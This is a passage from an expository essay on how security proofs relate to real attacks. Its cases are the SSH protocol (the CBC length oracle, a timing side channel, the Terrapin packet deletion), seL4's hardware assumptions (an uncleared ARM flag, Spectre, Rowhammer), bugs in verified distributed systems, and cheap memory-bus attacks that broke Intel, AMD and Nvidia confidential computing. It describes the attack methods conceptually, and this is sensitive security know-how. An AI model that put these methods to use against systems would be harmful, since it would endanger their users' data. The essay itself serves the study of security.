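In SSH-$NPC the starting value travels with the packet, so the attacker can choose it and win the left-or-right game every time. He submits two messages that differ only in their second block. On the left, that block begins with 32 zero bits, and on the right it begins with an acceptable packet length. He sends the first two ciphertext blocks he gets back to the server as the starting value and first block of a new packet. The server decrypts that first block to the original second block, by the CBC equation. If it disconnects at once, the length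 was zero and the sender is encrypting the left messages. If it waits for more data, the sender is encrypting the right ones.

The 2002 proof remains correct, but in its model a receiver never reads a length and waits, so the proof does not cover this attack. The model also has only a single error, from which an attacker learns that something failed, whereas OpenSSH revealed which check had failed. The website specification that allows either "unknown user" or "wrong password" has the same weakness. Merging the error messages would not have been enough because, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, the stages of decryption run one after another, so the time until the error can reveal which stage produced it.

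The other three proved variants resist the attack. In SSH-CTR, a block that the attacker moves to a new position is decrypted with a different part of the keystream, so the output reveals nothing about the original text. But the 2002 proof covered both SSH-CTR and SSH-$NPC and gave no reason to prefer either. Paterson and Watson (2010) therefore observe in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that SSH-CTR seemed to resist such attacks but that the existing analysis did not guarantee it.

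### A receiver with a buffer

Paterson and Watson tried to supply that guarantee by adding the missing behaviour to the model. Their attacker can send fragments of any size, which the receiver adds to a buffer. When the buffer holds a full block, the receiver decrypts it and checks the length. When enough bytes have arrived, it decrypts the rest and checks the MAC. A bad length, a bad MAC and a badly formed message each produce a different error, which the attacker sees. This choice is conservative because a real server might try to hide the reason for a failure but reveal it through timing, and an attacker who already has the reason gains nothing by measuring the timing.

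They proved that SSH-CTR satisfies the left-or-right property in this model, with the bound

> Adv(SSH-CTR) ≤ 2 Adv(forging a MAC) + 2 Adv(cipher) + 4 Adv(MAC output)

The left side is the attacker's advantage, which is how far the attacker's chance of winning differs from one half. The three terms on the right measure how well anyone can forge a MAC, distinguish the cipher from a random function, and distinguish the MAC's output from that of a random function. If all three are tiny, so is the advantage. The theorem holds for at most 2^32 packets in each direction, the number of values a 32-bit sequence number can take.

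Paterson and Watson say in their abstract that the model "accurately captures the capabilities of real-world attackers". It captures more of them than the 2002 model did, but it is narrower in scope. They copied the length checks from OpenSSH, and they list as a drawback that their results are now specific to that program. Anyone who wants the same guarantee for another implementation has to check that its receiver behaves the same way or redo the work.

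By then, administrators could use counter mode as a remedy. A British government advisory had recommended it, a standard for it already existed, and OpenSSH had made it the preferred option.

### New modes and a faulty definition

OpenSSH's programmers also kept adding modes. In 2012 they introduced encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the MAC over the encrypted packet instead of the plaintext. In 2013 they added ChaCha20-Poly1305, which combines a fast stream cipher with its own authentication code and became the default in 2015. They also added AES-GCM, another combined scheme. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to analyse any of the three under the conditions of SSH.

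They started from a general model of fragmented decryption that Boldyreva and colleagues had published in 2012, and discovered that its definition of confidentiality allowed trivial attacks on every scheme. No scheme could satisfy the definition, so any proof that one did must have been wrong. Unlike the 2009 failure, this one was in the formal work itself, and someone could have found it without examining an SSH server. They repaired the definition and added one for integrity, which requires that once an attacker has tampered with the stream, he cannot make the receiver output even a fragment of a message. They proved that all three new modes satisfy both definitions.

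The designers wanted to hide packet boundaries, but according to the same paper, every mode still fails to hide them from an attacker who interferes with the traffic, whether or not it encrypts the length field.

OpenSSH's source code handled all the modes in essentially one path, so Albrecht and colleagues had to separate them to write the models. In doing so, they found that the encrypt-then-MAC code checked the MAC at the wrong point, a mistake they call potentially dangerous. OpenSSH corrected it in version 7.3.

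They also broke the patch that OpenSSH had applied to CBC after the 2009 attack. Nobody had offered a proof for this patch. When a packet's length was bad, a patched server waited until 2^18 bytes had arrived and computed a MAC over them before disconnecting, so that every failure would look alike. But when the length was acceptable and the packet's MAC was wrong, the server had already computed one MAC before computing this one. On the test machine, rejecting a packet took about 880 microseconds with a bad length and 1,500 with an acceptable one. These are best-case figures for an attacker, measured on the server itself with no real network in between. With a probability of about 2^-19, the delay reveals 18 bits of plaintext.

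Many servers had not received the fix for the 2009 attack, so theorems about counter mode did not benefit their users. Scans in late 2015 and early 2016 each found about 17 million SSH servers. In the first scan, 130,980 OpenSSH servers were still open to the attack, and 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a smaller implementation, were open to a variant of it.

### The Terrapin attack

The Terrapin attack of 2023 deletes packets from the start of the encrypted stream without the client or server noticing. The attacker controls the network traffic but cannot break the encryption, so he needs no powers beyond those assumed in the earlier proofs.

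Suppose the server sends three unencrypted packets during the handshake, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The attacker inserts a fourth, of a type the client ignores.

| Event | Server's count of packets sent | Client's count of packets received |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake begins | 0 | 0 |
| Server's three handshake packets arrive | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker inserts a packet that the client ignores | 3 | 4 |
| Encryption begins; server sends packet 3, attacker deletes it | 4 | 4 |
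| Server sends packet 4, client accepts it | 5 | 5 |

The client expects packet 4 and receives packet 4, with a valid MAC. Bäumer and colleagues name two causes. The server signs only fixed parts of the handshake, so an inserted message does not invalidate the signature. SSH also does not reset the sequence numbers when encryption begins, so any mismatch created during the handshake persists.

They also identify where the proofs stopped describing SSH. The 2002 and 2016 proofs all assume that both counters are at 0 when encryption starts, which is false in the modes that the attack affects. The assumption is harmful because the attacker can make the counters differ. It must have looked like a harmless simplification, and it would have been one if both counters always started at 3.

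The 2009 and 2016 papers both correctly state, in their descriptions of the protocol, that the sequence number is zero at the start of the connection. The 2016 paper lists its model's simplifications, such as leaving out compression, but not the starting value it uses. That value appears only in the pseudocode, which the published paper omits.

Other researchers had analysed the handshake to check whether the server's identity was genuine and the key secret. An extra message that the client ignores affects neither. It does damage only in the encrypted channel, but the models of that channel began after the handshake. Cadé and Blanchet used a verification tool that could not store a changing counter, so they let the attacker supply the sequence numbers. This was conservative enough, but they did not check whether packets could go missing.

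Terrapin is less serious than the 2009 attack in one respect, since it does not reveal any plaintext. Its main practical use is to delete a message in which the server announces optional features. The client may then fall back on an older signature algorithm, or fail to turn on a defence introduced in OpenSSH 9.5 against attackers who infer what someone is typing from the timing of keystrokes. By also exploiting separate bugs in the AsyncSSH library, an attacker with an account on the same server can log a victim in to a session that the attacker controls.

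The Terrapin attack works best against ChaCha20-Poly1305. With encrypt-then-MAC, it has a good chance of success in CBC mode and a low one in counter mode. It does not affect AES-GCM or the older form of counter mode that Paterson and Watson had analysed. In that older form, deleting a packet puts the keystream out of step, so the next packet decrypts to nonsense and fails the MAC check. Bäumer and colleagues scanned servers and found that 71.6% supported an affected mode and 63.2% listed one as their first choice.

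The repair, known as strict key exchange, resets the counters to 0 when the keys take effect and ends the connection if an unexpected message arrives during the handshake. Both client and server have to support it. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors the researchers had notified had released patches. A scan that January found more than 3.4 million patched servers, less than a quarter of the total.

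In 2010 researchers had revised the model to fit SSH. Strict key exchange instead changes SSH itself, so the proofs' assumption about the counters is now true wherever both sides use it. The designers of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, had made the same change in 2015, after a researcher described a similar attack on a draft of version 1.3.

### What the proofs were worth

The cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued that people often read more into proofs of this kind than the proofs establish, and SSH is good evidence for this. The 2005 draft turned a theorem about an algorithm into a promise about applications. It was written by the people who had proved the theorem, so the mistake can't be explained by ignorance of the theorem's limits. Years later, slides for a working group of the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, listed the 2016 paper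 among several analyses of SSH and introduced Terrapin with the words "So we all thought it was safe". In 2009, Albrecht and colleagues had rightly asked how we know, when someone proves a modified protocol secure, that the modification has fixed the real one.

Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, defended rigorous analysis in a reply to Koblitz and Menezes. This history also supports his side. When the 2009 attack appeared, the remedy was ready because Bellare and colleagues had worked out and analysed counter mode seven years earlier. Writing precise models exposed a bug in OpenSSH and a definition that no scheme could meet. After Terrapin, Bäumer and colleagues could point to the exact line of the model that was false, which would be impossible if the argument were only a general impression that the design is sound. OpenSSH's patch for CBC, which had no proof, failed against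 an attack closely related to the one it was supposed to stop.

The proofs deserve less credit for counter mode's survival than this may suggest. SSH-$NPC had the same proof in 2002 and was still broken, so in 2009 administrators who had chosen SSH-CTR because of that proof would have been partly lucky. From 2010 they had better grounds for that choice. The SSH evidence suggests that Koblitz and Menezes are right about how people use the theorems, which is a reason to state the theorems more carefully but not to do without them.

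### Whether the models converged

Böhme, who works on software security, proposes vulnerability-guided hardening, in which researchers use each attack as a counterexample to improve the method of proof as well as to repair the broken system. Paterson and Watson did this when they added to their model the behaviour that the 2009 attack exploited. The 2016 work extended the improved method to new modes and to integrity.

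If this process converged, each round would leave less of the real protocol outside the model. That seems to have happened for one fixed scheme, counter mode in its original form. The later model includes what the earlier one lacked, and none of the attacks described here breaks the scheme. It did not happen for SSH as a whole, for two reasons.

An attack prompts researchers to correct only the part of the model that it exploits. After the 2009 attack, they improved the treatment of lengths, fragments and error messages. The assumption about the counters was already in the 2002 model, and it remained through fourteen years of revision because no attack on SSH had exploited it. Comparing every feature of the model's starting state with the source code is tedious and produces no new theorem, but it could have revealed the assumption without an attack.

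The protocol also changed while researchers were studying it. The modes most exposed to Terrapin date from 2012 and 2013, after the first round of repairs, and Bäumer and colleagues attribute the loss of channel integrity to the algorithms and countermeasures that SSH had accumulated. In the 2016 scans, servers' first choices included 199 different combinations of encryption and MAC algorithms. A proof for one combination gives little assurance about another, and OpenSSH's programmers could add a mode much faster than anyone could analyse it. Removing behaviour from the protocol, as strict key exchange does, may therefore bring it closer to its models than refining the models again would.

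## The seL4 kernel: what a machine-checked proof assumes about hardware

The SSH proofs covered a mathematical description of the protocol, while programmers wrote the software separately. The proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel from Sydney, cover the C code. A mistake in that code can no longer make the program differ from what was proved, so most of the remaining doubt concerns the hardware.

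A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. It decides which program runs next, gives each program its own memory, passes messages between programs and controls their access to the hardware. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore controls everything. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of code and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. seL4 has roughly ten thousand lines. It is a microkernel, so file systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and a fault in one need not spread to the rest. Heiser's group studied known critical vulnerabilities in Linux and concluded that a microkernel design, even without a proof, would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical.

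Programs on seL4 act through capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory, and grants certain rights to it. The kernel refuses any request made without the required capability.

### Proving the C code correct

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published what they believed was the first formal proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means that the code always follows its specification, which in this case describes what the kernel does in response to every request and interrupt. The theorem has this form:

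> Every behaviour of the C code is a behaviour that the specification allows.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 25 person-years. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover with a small core program that checks every step, so a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely.

Klein reports in *Correct OS kernel?* that 16 bugs turned up after some initial debugging, through months of student projects, a port to another processor and a static analysis tool. Verification then found 144 more in the C code. Most were mistakes such as typos and misreadings of the specification, but almost all could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the code tested for zero to detect that no interrupt was waiting, but the ARM interrupt controller signals this with 0xFF.

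If the proof's assumptions hold, nobody can crash the kernel with a malformed request or use a buffer overflow to run code inside it. Klein adds that the team had not yet proved seL4 secure.

### No information between partitions

Four years later the group proved a property closer to what people mean by security. An operator can divide the programs on a seL4 machine into partitions, such as one for secret documents and one for internet access, and set a policy for which partitions may send information to which others. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel enforces this policy. Their argument has the usual four steps.

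1. System model: a state machine that includes memory, processor registers and the kernel's own data. It has no clock. Time appears only as a series of timer interrupts, at which the kernel moves to the next partition on a fixed schedule.
2. Threat model: once the system has started, every program outside the kernel is malicious, and all of them cooperate. They know the kernel's code and the configuration, and may run any instructions and make any kernel call. They want to read or infer what another partition contains. They have no physical access to the machine.
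3. Assumptions: the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and the start-up code are correct. The machine has a single processor, and its devices cannot read or write memory directly. All interrupts except the timer's are off. The operator has configured the policy correctly.
4. Asserted property: information passes between partitions only where the policy allows, leaving aside anything a program can learn from timing.

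The central lemma compares two possible states of the machine:

Suppose two states look the same to partition p and to the scheduler, and also to the running partition if the policy lets it send to p. Then after one step they still look the same to p.

Suppose two machines are identical except for a secret key held in partition 1, and the policy forbids partition 1 from sending anything to partition 2. By the lemma, the state visible to partition 2 is the same on both machines after every step, so no program in partition 2 can determine which key its machine holds.

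This proof took much less effort than the first, at 51 person-months and 27,756 lines, because the team could reason about the specification and use the 2009 theorem to carry the result down to the C code, by then 8,830 lines. They estimate that this approach saved about nine tenths of the effort. But because of the refinement paradox described earlier, they also had to remove from the specification every open choice whose outcome a user's program could observe, which took 23 of the 51 person-months.

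The proof also revealed ways to leak information that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. If two partitions hold capabilities to the same object, one might detect whether the other has given its capability up. The team left the kernel unchanged and added an assumption that the operator stores a spare copy of every such capability where no partition can reach it, so no partition ever holds the last one.

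Later work has verified some of the assumptions behind the original proof. Heiser describes an automatic check that the binary produced by the compiler matches the C code, so a buggy or malicious compiler no longer undermines the proof on platforms where the team has run this check.

### The flag the kernel never cleared

Murray and colleagues warned of a gap that the proof would not reveal. Suppose somebody moved seL4 to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them when switching partitions. One partition could leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

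Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a gap, according to Murray and van Oorschot. It was on the ARMv6 platform for which the team had already verified seL4, so it did not arise from porting the kernel to a new processor.

ARM processors have two instructions that help programs share memory safely. LDREX reads a memory location and sets a flag, the load-exclusive monitor. STREX writes to the location only if the flag is still set, and reports whether it succeeded. The kernel did not clear the flag when it switched partitions. In principle, a program could choose whether to run LDREX just before its turn ended, and a program in the next partition could detect that choice by trying STREX. This would pass one bit at each switch. Murray and van Oorschot say only that a thread could "conceivably" signal this way, and don't estimate the channel's speed.

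The formal hardware model omitted the flag because the kernel never used it. This did not affect the 2009 proof, since a flag the kernel never reads cannot change what the kernel does. The team then reused the model in the information-flow proof, where the omission was harmful because other programs could read the flag.

A theorem prover forces its users to write down every premise that the derivation uses, but it cannot compare those premises with an actual chip. Murray and colleagues had stated in general terms that programs could observe only the registers and memory in the model, though nobody had written down that the chip had no other state a program could use. The monitor shows that Heiser's claim is too strong when he writes that machine-checked reasoning makes unstated assumptions impossible because a proof that depends on one will not succeed.

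The seL4 team responded more thoroughly than the SSH researchers had in their first repairs. To find out whether the kernel was failing to clear anything else of the same kind, they started work within months on a proof about a much more detailed model of the ARM instruction set, which other researchers had tested against real processors. They completed this proof and connected it to their model of the kernel, though it was still unpublished in 2018. Murray and van Oorschot think someone reading through the instruction-set model might also have found any remaining state, but that the proof gave more confidence that nothing had been missed.

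### Spectre and Rowhammer

A model of the instruction set describes the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. The Spectre attack, which became public in January 2018, uses this timing.

Reading from main memory is slow, so a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. It also guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the likely instructions before it knows whether it needs them. Murray and van Oorschot give this piece of C as an example:

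> if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }

The programmer has made sure that nothing reads past the end of the array a. An attacker who can choose i may get around the check as follows:

1. He supplies many acceptable values of i, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed.
2. He supplies a value that points past the end of the array, to a secret. The processor reads the secret before it has finished the check.
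3. Later instructions use the secret to pick another address, and the processor loads the data at that address into the cache.
4. The check fails. The processor throws away the results, but the data stay in the cache.
5. The attacker times some memory reads. The fast one reveals the address, and the address reveals the secret.

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, uses seL4 and Spectre as an example of an "unknown unknown", a security requirement that people recognise only after someone exploits its absence. He says that Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. Spectre did violate confidentiality in the everyday sense, but seL4's theorem does not cover timing channels. Murray and colleagues excluded them in the introduction, threat model and discussion of their paper, and wrote that timing channels through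 shared caches "certainly exist" in seL4. So they knew about this type of leak five years before Spectre. The new discovery was that a processor could be induced to load secrets that the program, as written, never reads.

Rowhammer violates the seL4 proofs' assumption that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. By repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring rows that he has no right to change. Because the kernel keeps its own data in the same memory, the 2009 correctness theorem does not apply to a machine on which the attack works. A processor vulnerable to Spectre, by contrast, may conform exactly to its manual, since the manual does not rule out leaks of secret data through timing.

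Neither bit-flip attacks nor timing attacks refute seL4's theorems. The theorems assume hardware on which bits do not flip, and their conclusions do not cover information leaked through timing. Users still have reason to care, because a key leaked through timing does as much harm as one leaked any other way. They are also unlikely to have understood these limits beforehand. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page explaining why the proofs do not guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal methods, needed about a week to understand the main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

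Operators can reduce timing leaks by emptying the caches at every partition switch or reserving part of the cache for each partition, but both methods slow the system. Murray and colleagues left the choice to whoever deploys it. By January 2025, the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines, but Heiser wrote in that month's revision of his paper that none of the verification work deals with timing leaks. He called them a "major unsolved research problem" and said his group was at the forefront of solving it. seL4 also has an analysis of the longest time any kernel operation can take. This helps with meeting deadlines, but a program can meet its deadline and still reveal a secret by how long it took.

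### Where verified systems fail

One kernel provides little evidence about verified software in general. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which had a machine-checked proof about its code. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even when messages are lost or machines crash.

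The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the source code and documentation, listing the assumptions and trying to break them. They wrote test cases, and a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

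| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system) | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

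Most of the shim-layer bugs came from ordinary mistakes about the environment. Chapar's servers used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, but they ran an algorithm designed for a reliable network, so a late duplicate could overwrite newer data. Verdi's programmers expected a client's request to arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when it did not. Another crash came from the verified code itself. If a recovering machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in Verdi ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

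Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the specification bug in the table by changing seven lines of IronFleet so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests. The modified code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification left the requirement out, but said that their definition of correctness did not include it. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect the guarantee. Shaw (2026) warns in *Correctness, confidence, and context* against assuming that a formal specification captures everything one cares about. This disagreement is a small example, since two groups of experts expected different things from the same specification.

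Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the verified code carried out the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 such mistakes among 555 bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but finding no protocol bugs in the verified code is still impressive. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, notes that Raft, the protocol Verdi implements, has a formally specified design, but that the correctness of an unverified implementation depends on its programmers' assumptions.

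The study is weaker evidence about where the remaining faults are, because it excluded bugs in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware. Reading source code was also unlikely to reveal a hardware fault such as Rowhammer. Fonseca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the remaining faults lie in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code, rather than in the much larger operating system and hardware below it.

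Bugs in proof tools matter more as people use language models to write proofs. A sound checker applies the same rules to every proof, so a checked proof does not depend on the reliability of its author. Shaw argues that generative AI yields results that are only probably right, so any assurance about them is probabilistic. That seems correct for a specification written by a language model, but not for a checked proof. A checked proof does still depend on the tools around the checker. IronFleet's build tool would have passed a program that asserted a falsehood, as long as the prover crashed. Software that generates thousands of proof attempts would probably hit such a fault sooner than a person would.

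### What a proof removes from suspicion

Klein says that the seL4 proof serves to "take 7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so that attackers and auditors have to concentrate on what is left. He calls this a big deal, but no silver bullet. The start-up code, which the proof did not cover, probably explains why he counts 7,500 lines rather than 8,700.

The evidence supports Klein. The monitor, Spectre and Rowhammer all fall within what he left unproved, and nearly all of the 16 bugs were outside the verified code. An auditor who had started from the list of assumptions would have looked in the right places and had far less to search than usual, when a fault may be anywhere in millions of lines.

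Checking the assumptions saves less work than the number of lines suggests, though. Murray and colleagues call it "a much simpler job" than establishing information-flow security directly. That is fair for the configuration, which an operator can inspect, but optimistic for the hardware. The ARM instruction-set model alone is about 7,000 lines in the language of a theorem prover, and chip makers do not publish everything that happens beneath the instruction set, so most auditors of a seL4 system will have to trust the processor.

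### The price of the assumptions

Meeting some of the proof's assumptions restricts how the system can be used. A device such as a network card normally sends an interrupt when it has data. The information-flow theorem requires these interrupts to be off, because the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Each driver must therefore check its device repeatedly for events. Devices also cannot transfer data to memory on their own, and operators cannot remove a communication channel between partitions once the system is running.

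Toby Murray and colleagues pointed out that other kernels built for strict separation have similar restrictions. Five years later, Murray and van Oorschot called disabled interrupts "a severe deployment restriction for many". The two statements are compatible, since a restriction may be acceptable in a military gateway but not in a car or a phone.

Some users don't need all the protection the theorem covers. Murray and van Oorschot mention the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a device whose programs all come from trusted authors. Its designers want isolated memory but aren't worried about anyone signalling through interrupts. If they leave interrupts on, however, no part of the theorem applies to their system, including the part about memory. A version of the theorem that covers only memory may well be true, but as of 2018 nobody had proved it.

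Changes made for the sake of a proof can also do harm outside the model. The team added the fixed partition schedule to seL4 to prove that no information leaks through stored data, but Murray and van Oorschot note that it may have introduced new timing channels. In other cases, it is unclear whether the change improves security. Dowling and Paterson proved the security of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, only after adding an extra message to it. The proof does not establish whether that message stops a real attack or only makes the mathematics easier. The extra message slows the connection, and the proof does not cover the original protocol. Virgil Gligor uses the term "dangling proof" for a proof about a system that nobody has built.

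Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is worth when one of its many assumptions is false, and say that nobody can measure this yet. The proof's remaining value depends on which assumption fails. On the platform with the uncleared flag, the kernel still kept partitions from passing information through memory and ordinary registers. A Rowhammer attack could in principle change anything in memory, but until a bit flips, the kernel behaves as proved. If an operator turns interrupts back on, the information-flow theorem no longer applies, but the 2009 theorem does, so an attacker still cannot take over the kernel with a buffer overflow.

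## Confidential computing: physical attacks declared out of scope

The seL4 proofs exclude attackers with physical access to the machine. That is reasonable when the machine is in its owner's building, but a company that rents a server in a cloud provider's data centre cannot stop the provider's staff from opening the case. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processor features for such customers under the name confidential computing. In 2025 researchers defeated all three companies' versions with cheap hardware attached to the memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products had never covered such attacks.

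### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer in which the operating system cannot read or change a running program's data. The processor keeps the data in readable form only inside its own package and encrypts whatever it sends to the memory modules. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect selected code and data in an area called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer usually rents. Nvidia's version covers the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models.

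Customers also need some way to tell from a distance that the server really uses this protection. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can produce a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. This is attestation. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, describe how it works on an Intel server with one processor:

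1. Intel builds a secret key into each processor and keeps a copy.
2. From that key Intel derives a second one, and issues a certificate for it.
3. The server uses the second key to certify an attestation key.
4. The attestation key signs a report on the code that is running.
5. The customer follows the signatures back to Intel and, if they are in order, sends the data.

Anyone who gets hold of the attestation key can therefore sign a false report, and the customer will find the signatures in order.

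Johnson and colleagues, who work at Intel, also explain the purpose of confidential computing, writing that most owners of cloud hardware would like to tell customers that "you don't have to trust us" to keep the data secret.

### The argument for current servers

Intel and AMD spread the argument over several documents. Put together, it has these steps:

1. System model: the processor encrypts everything that leaves its package for memory, with keys that no outside software can read. If unprotected software asks for protected memory, the hardware returns a fixed pattern instead of the data.
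2. Threat model: the attacker controls the operating system and the hypervisor, and on AMD machines the motherboard's firmware too. On Intel machines he may also get a single look at the encrypted memory, for instance after a forced restart. He does not watch it change, alter it or put old contents back. AMD simply calls physical attacks out of scope.
3. Assumptions: the processor and its firmware work as documented, and the attestation keys stay secret. The layout of memory, which the firmware checks at start-up, does not change afterwards.
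4. Asserted property: no outside software can read, alter or roll back protected memory, and a valid attestation report describes the code that is really running.

Nvidia's protection relies partly on the main processor's attestation, so it inherits these limits.

### How SGX lost its replay protection

Early SGX assumed a stronger attacker. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) set the security perimeter at the edge of the processor package and treated the memory chips as untrusted. The design had to detect replay, in which an attacker saves the encrypted contents of a memory location and puts them back later.

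Suppose an enclave allows three attempts at a PIN and stores the number remaining in encrypted form. After a wrong guess, it overwrites 3 with 2. An attacker who restores the old ciphertext resets the count to 3, and can do this as often as he likes without knowing the encryption key. The old data still decrypt correctly, even though they are out of date. Engineers use the term "freshness" for the missing guarantee that the enclave reads the most recent data written.

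Version counters, like SSH's sequence numbers, can expose a replay, but an attacker can roll back counters kept in ordinary memory along with the data. Early SGX therefore arranged the counters in a tree, in which each level protects the one below and the top level stays inside the processor.

The tree added overhead because the processor had to fetch counters from several levels to check one piece of data. According to *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a new server design, the overheads limited enclaves to 128–256 megabytes, while the later server version of SGX scales to 512 gigabytes. Each extra level multiplied the memory the tree could protect by eight, so going from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes, a factor of 4,096 (8^4), would have taken four more levels, and Intel removed the tree instead.

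Johnson and colleagues published a table comparing the two versions. Both stop software from reading, changing or replaying protected memory. Intel (2026) gives a similar table in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, for SGX and TDX in a default mode and in an optional one with an added integrity check. For physical attackers, the two tables together look like this:

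| Does the design stop a physical attacker from... | Early SGX | Server SGX (2021 table) | Default mode (2026 table) | Integrity mode (2026 table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading memory? | Yes | Yes, with a footnote | Partly | Partly |
| changing memory? | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| replaying old memory? | Yes | No | No | No |

The footnote limits the "Yes" to an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. A running server changes its data all the time, so this excludes most of the protection that "Yes" implies. The newer table describes the same protection more accurately as "Partly".

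Early SGX also had gaps. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed that someone watching the connection between processor and memory could see which addresses a program used, because SGX did not encrypt them. But this attacker could not replace current data with old data undetected.

The threat model had changed, but Intel deliberately kept the SGX name and programming interface. Its main aim, Johnson and colleagues write, was for existing SGX software to just work on the new servers. A program that relied on replay protection for a PIN counter would run on them without error, but its security argument would no longer hold against a physical attacker.

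In *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals*, a message to the Linux developers' mailing list, Dr. Greg (2020) discussed draft documentation that openly described the loss of integrity and replay protection. According to the draft, exploiting the loss would take an interposer, a device placed on the connection between the processor and the memory. Researchers built such devices five years later.

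### The attacks of 2025

The attacks exploited two weaknesses in server memory encryption. The first is that it is deterministic, so the same 16-byte block of data always produces the same ciphertext at a given address and under a given key. If a program stores only "yes" or "no" in a block, an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can recognise every later "yes" at that address. Intel calls a collection of such matches a dictionary, and notes that mixing in a random value once only makes the dictionary larger. WireTap and TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere, used this weakness to recover cryptographic keys.

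Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploited the start-up check. Without the tree, Intel needed another way to ensure that no two addresses led to the same protected location, since an attacker could use the second address to bypass the access controls. Johnson and colleagues had found no hardware that could detect every such case while the server was running, so the firmware checks for them once, before it turns SGX on. The researchers' device behaves normally during start-up. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

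| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX | The attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP; Nvidia's GPU protection by way of stolen keys | Cryptographic keys, in some cases attestation keys from fully updated machines |

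The first price comes from KU Leuven, the second from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and the third from The Hacker News. The attacker needs physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the threat model already assumes the attacker has. According to an account that Schneier quotes, the attack takes three minutes.

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks fell outside the protection boundary it had stated in the 2021 paper. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended the optional integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said that the TEE.fail research did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)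 stated that physical attacks were out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD planned no mitigations.

### What changed in 2026

Intel's newer table is an improvement because it lists the missing protection plainly. Intel first issued it in November 2025, the month after TEE.fail, and revised the document in April 2026. The integrity mode is also an improvement. It stores an authentication code with each 64-byte line of memory and checks the code whenever the processor reads the line. The code takes up space that would otherwise hold error-correction data, so turning on the mode sacrifices some reliability.

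The code covers only the encrypted data, their address and a few status bits. It contains no version number, so if an attacker restores an old line together with its old code, the check still succeeds.

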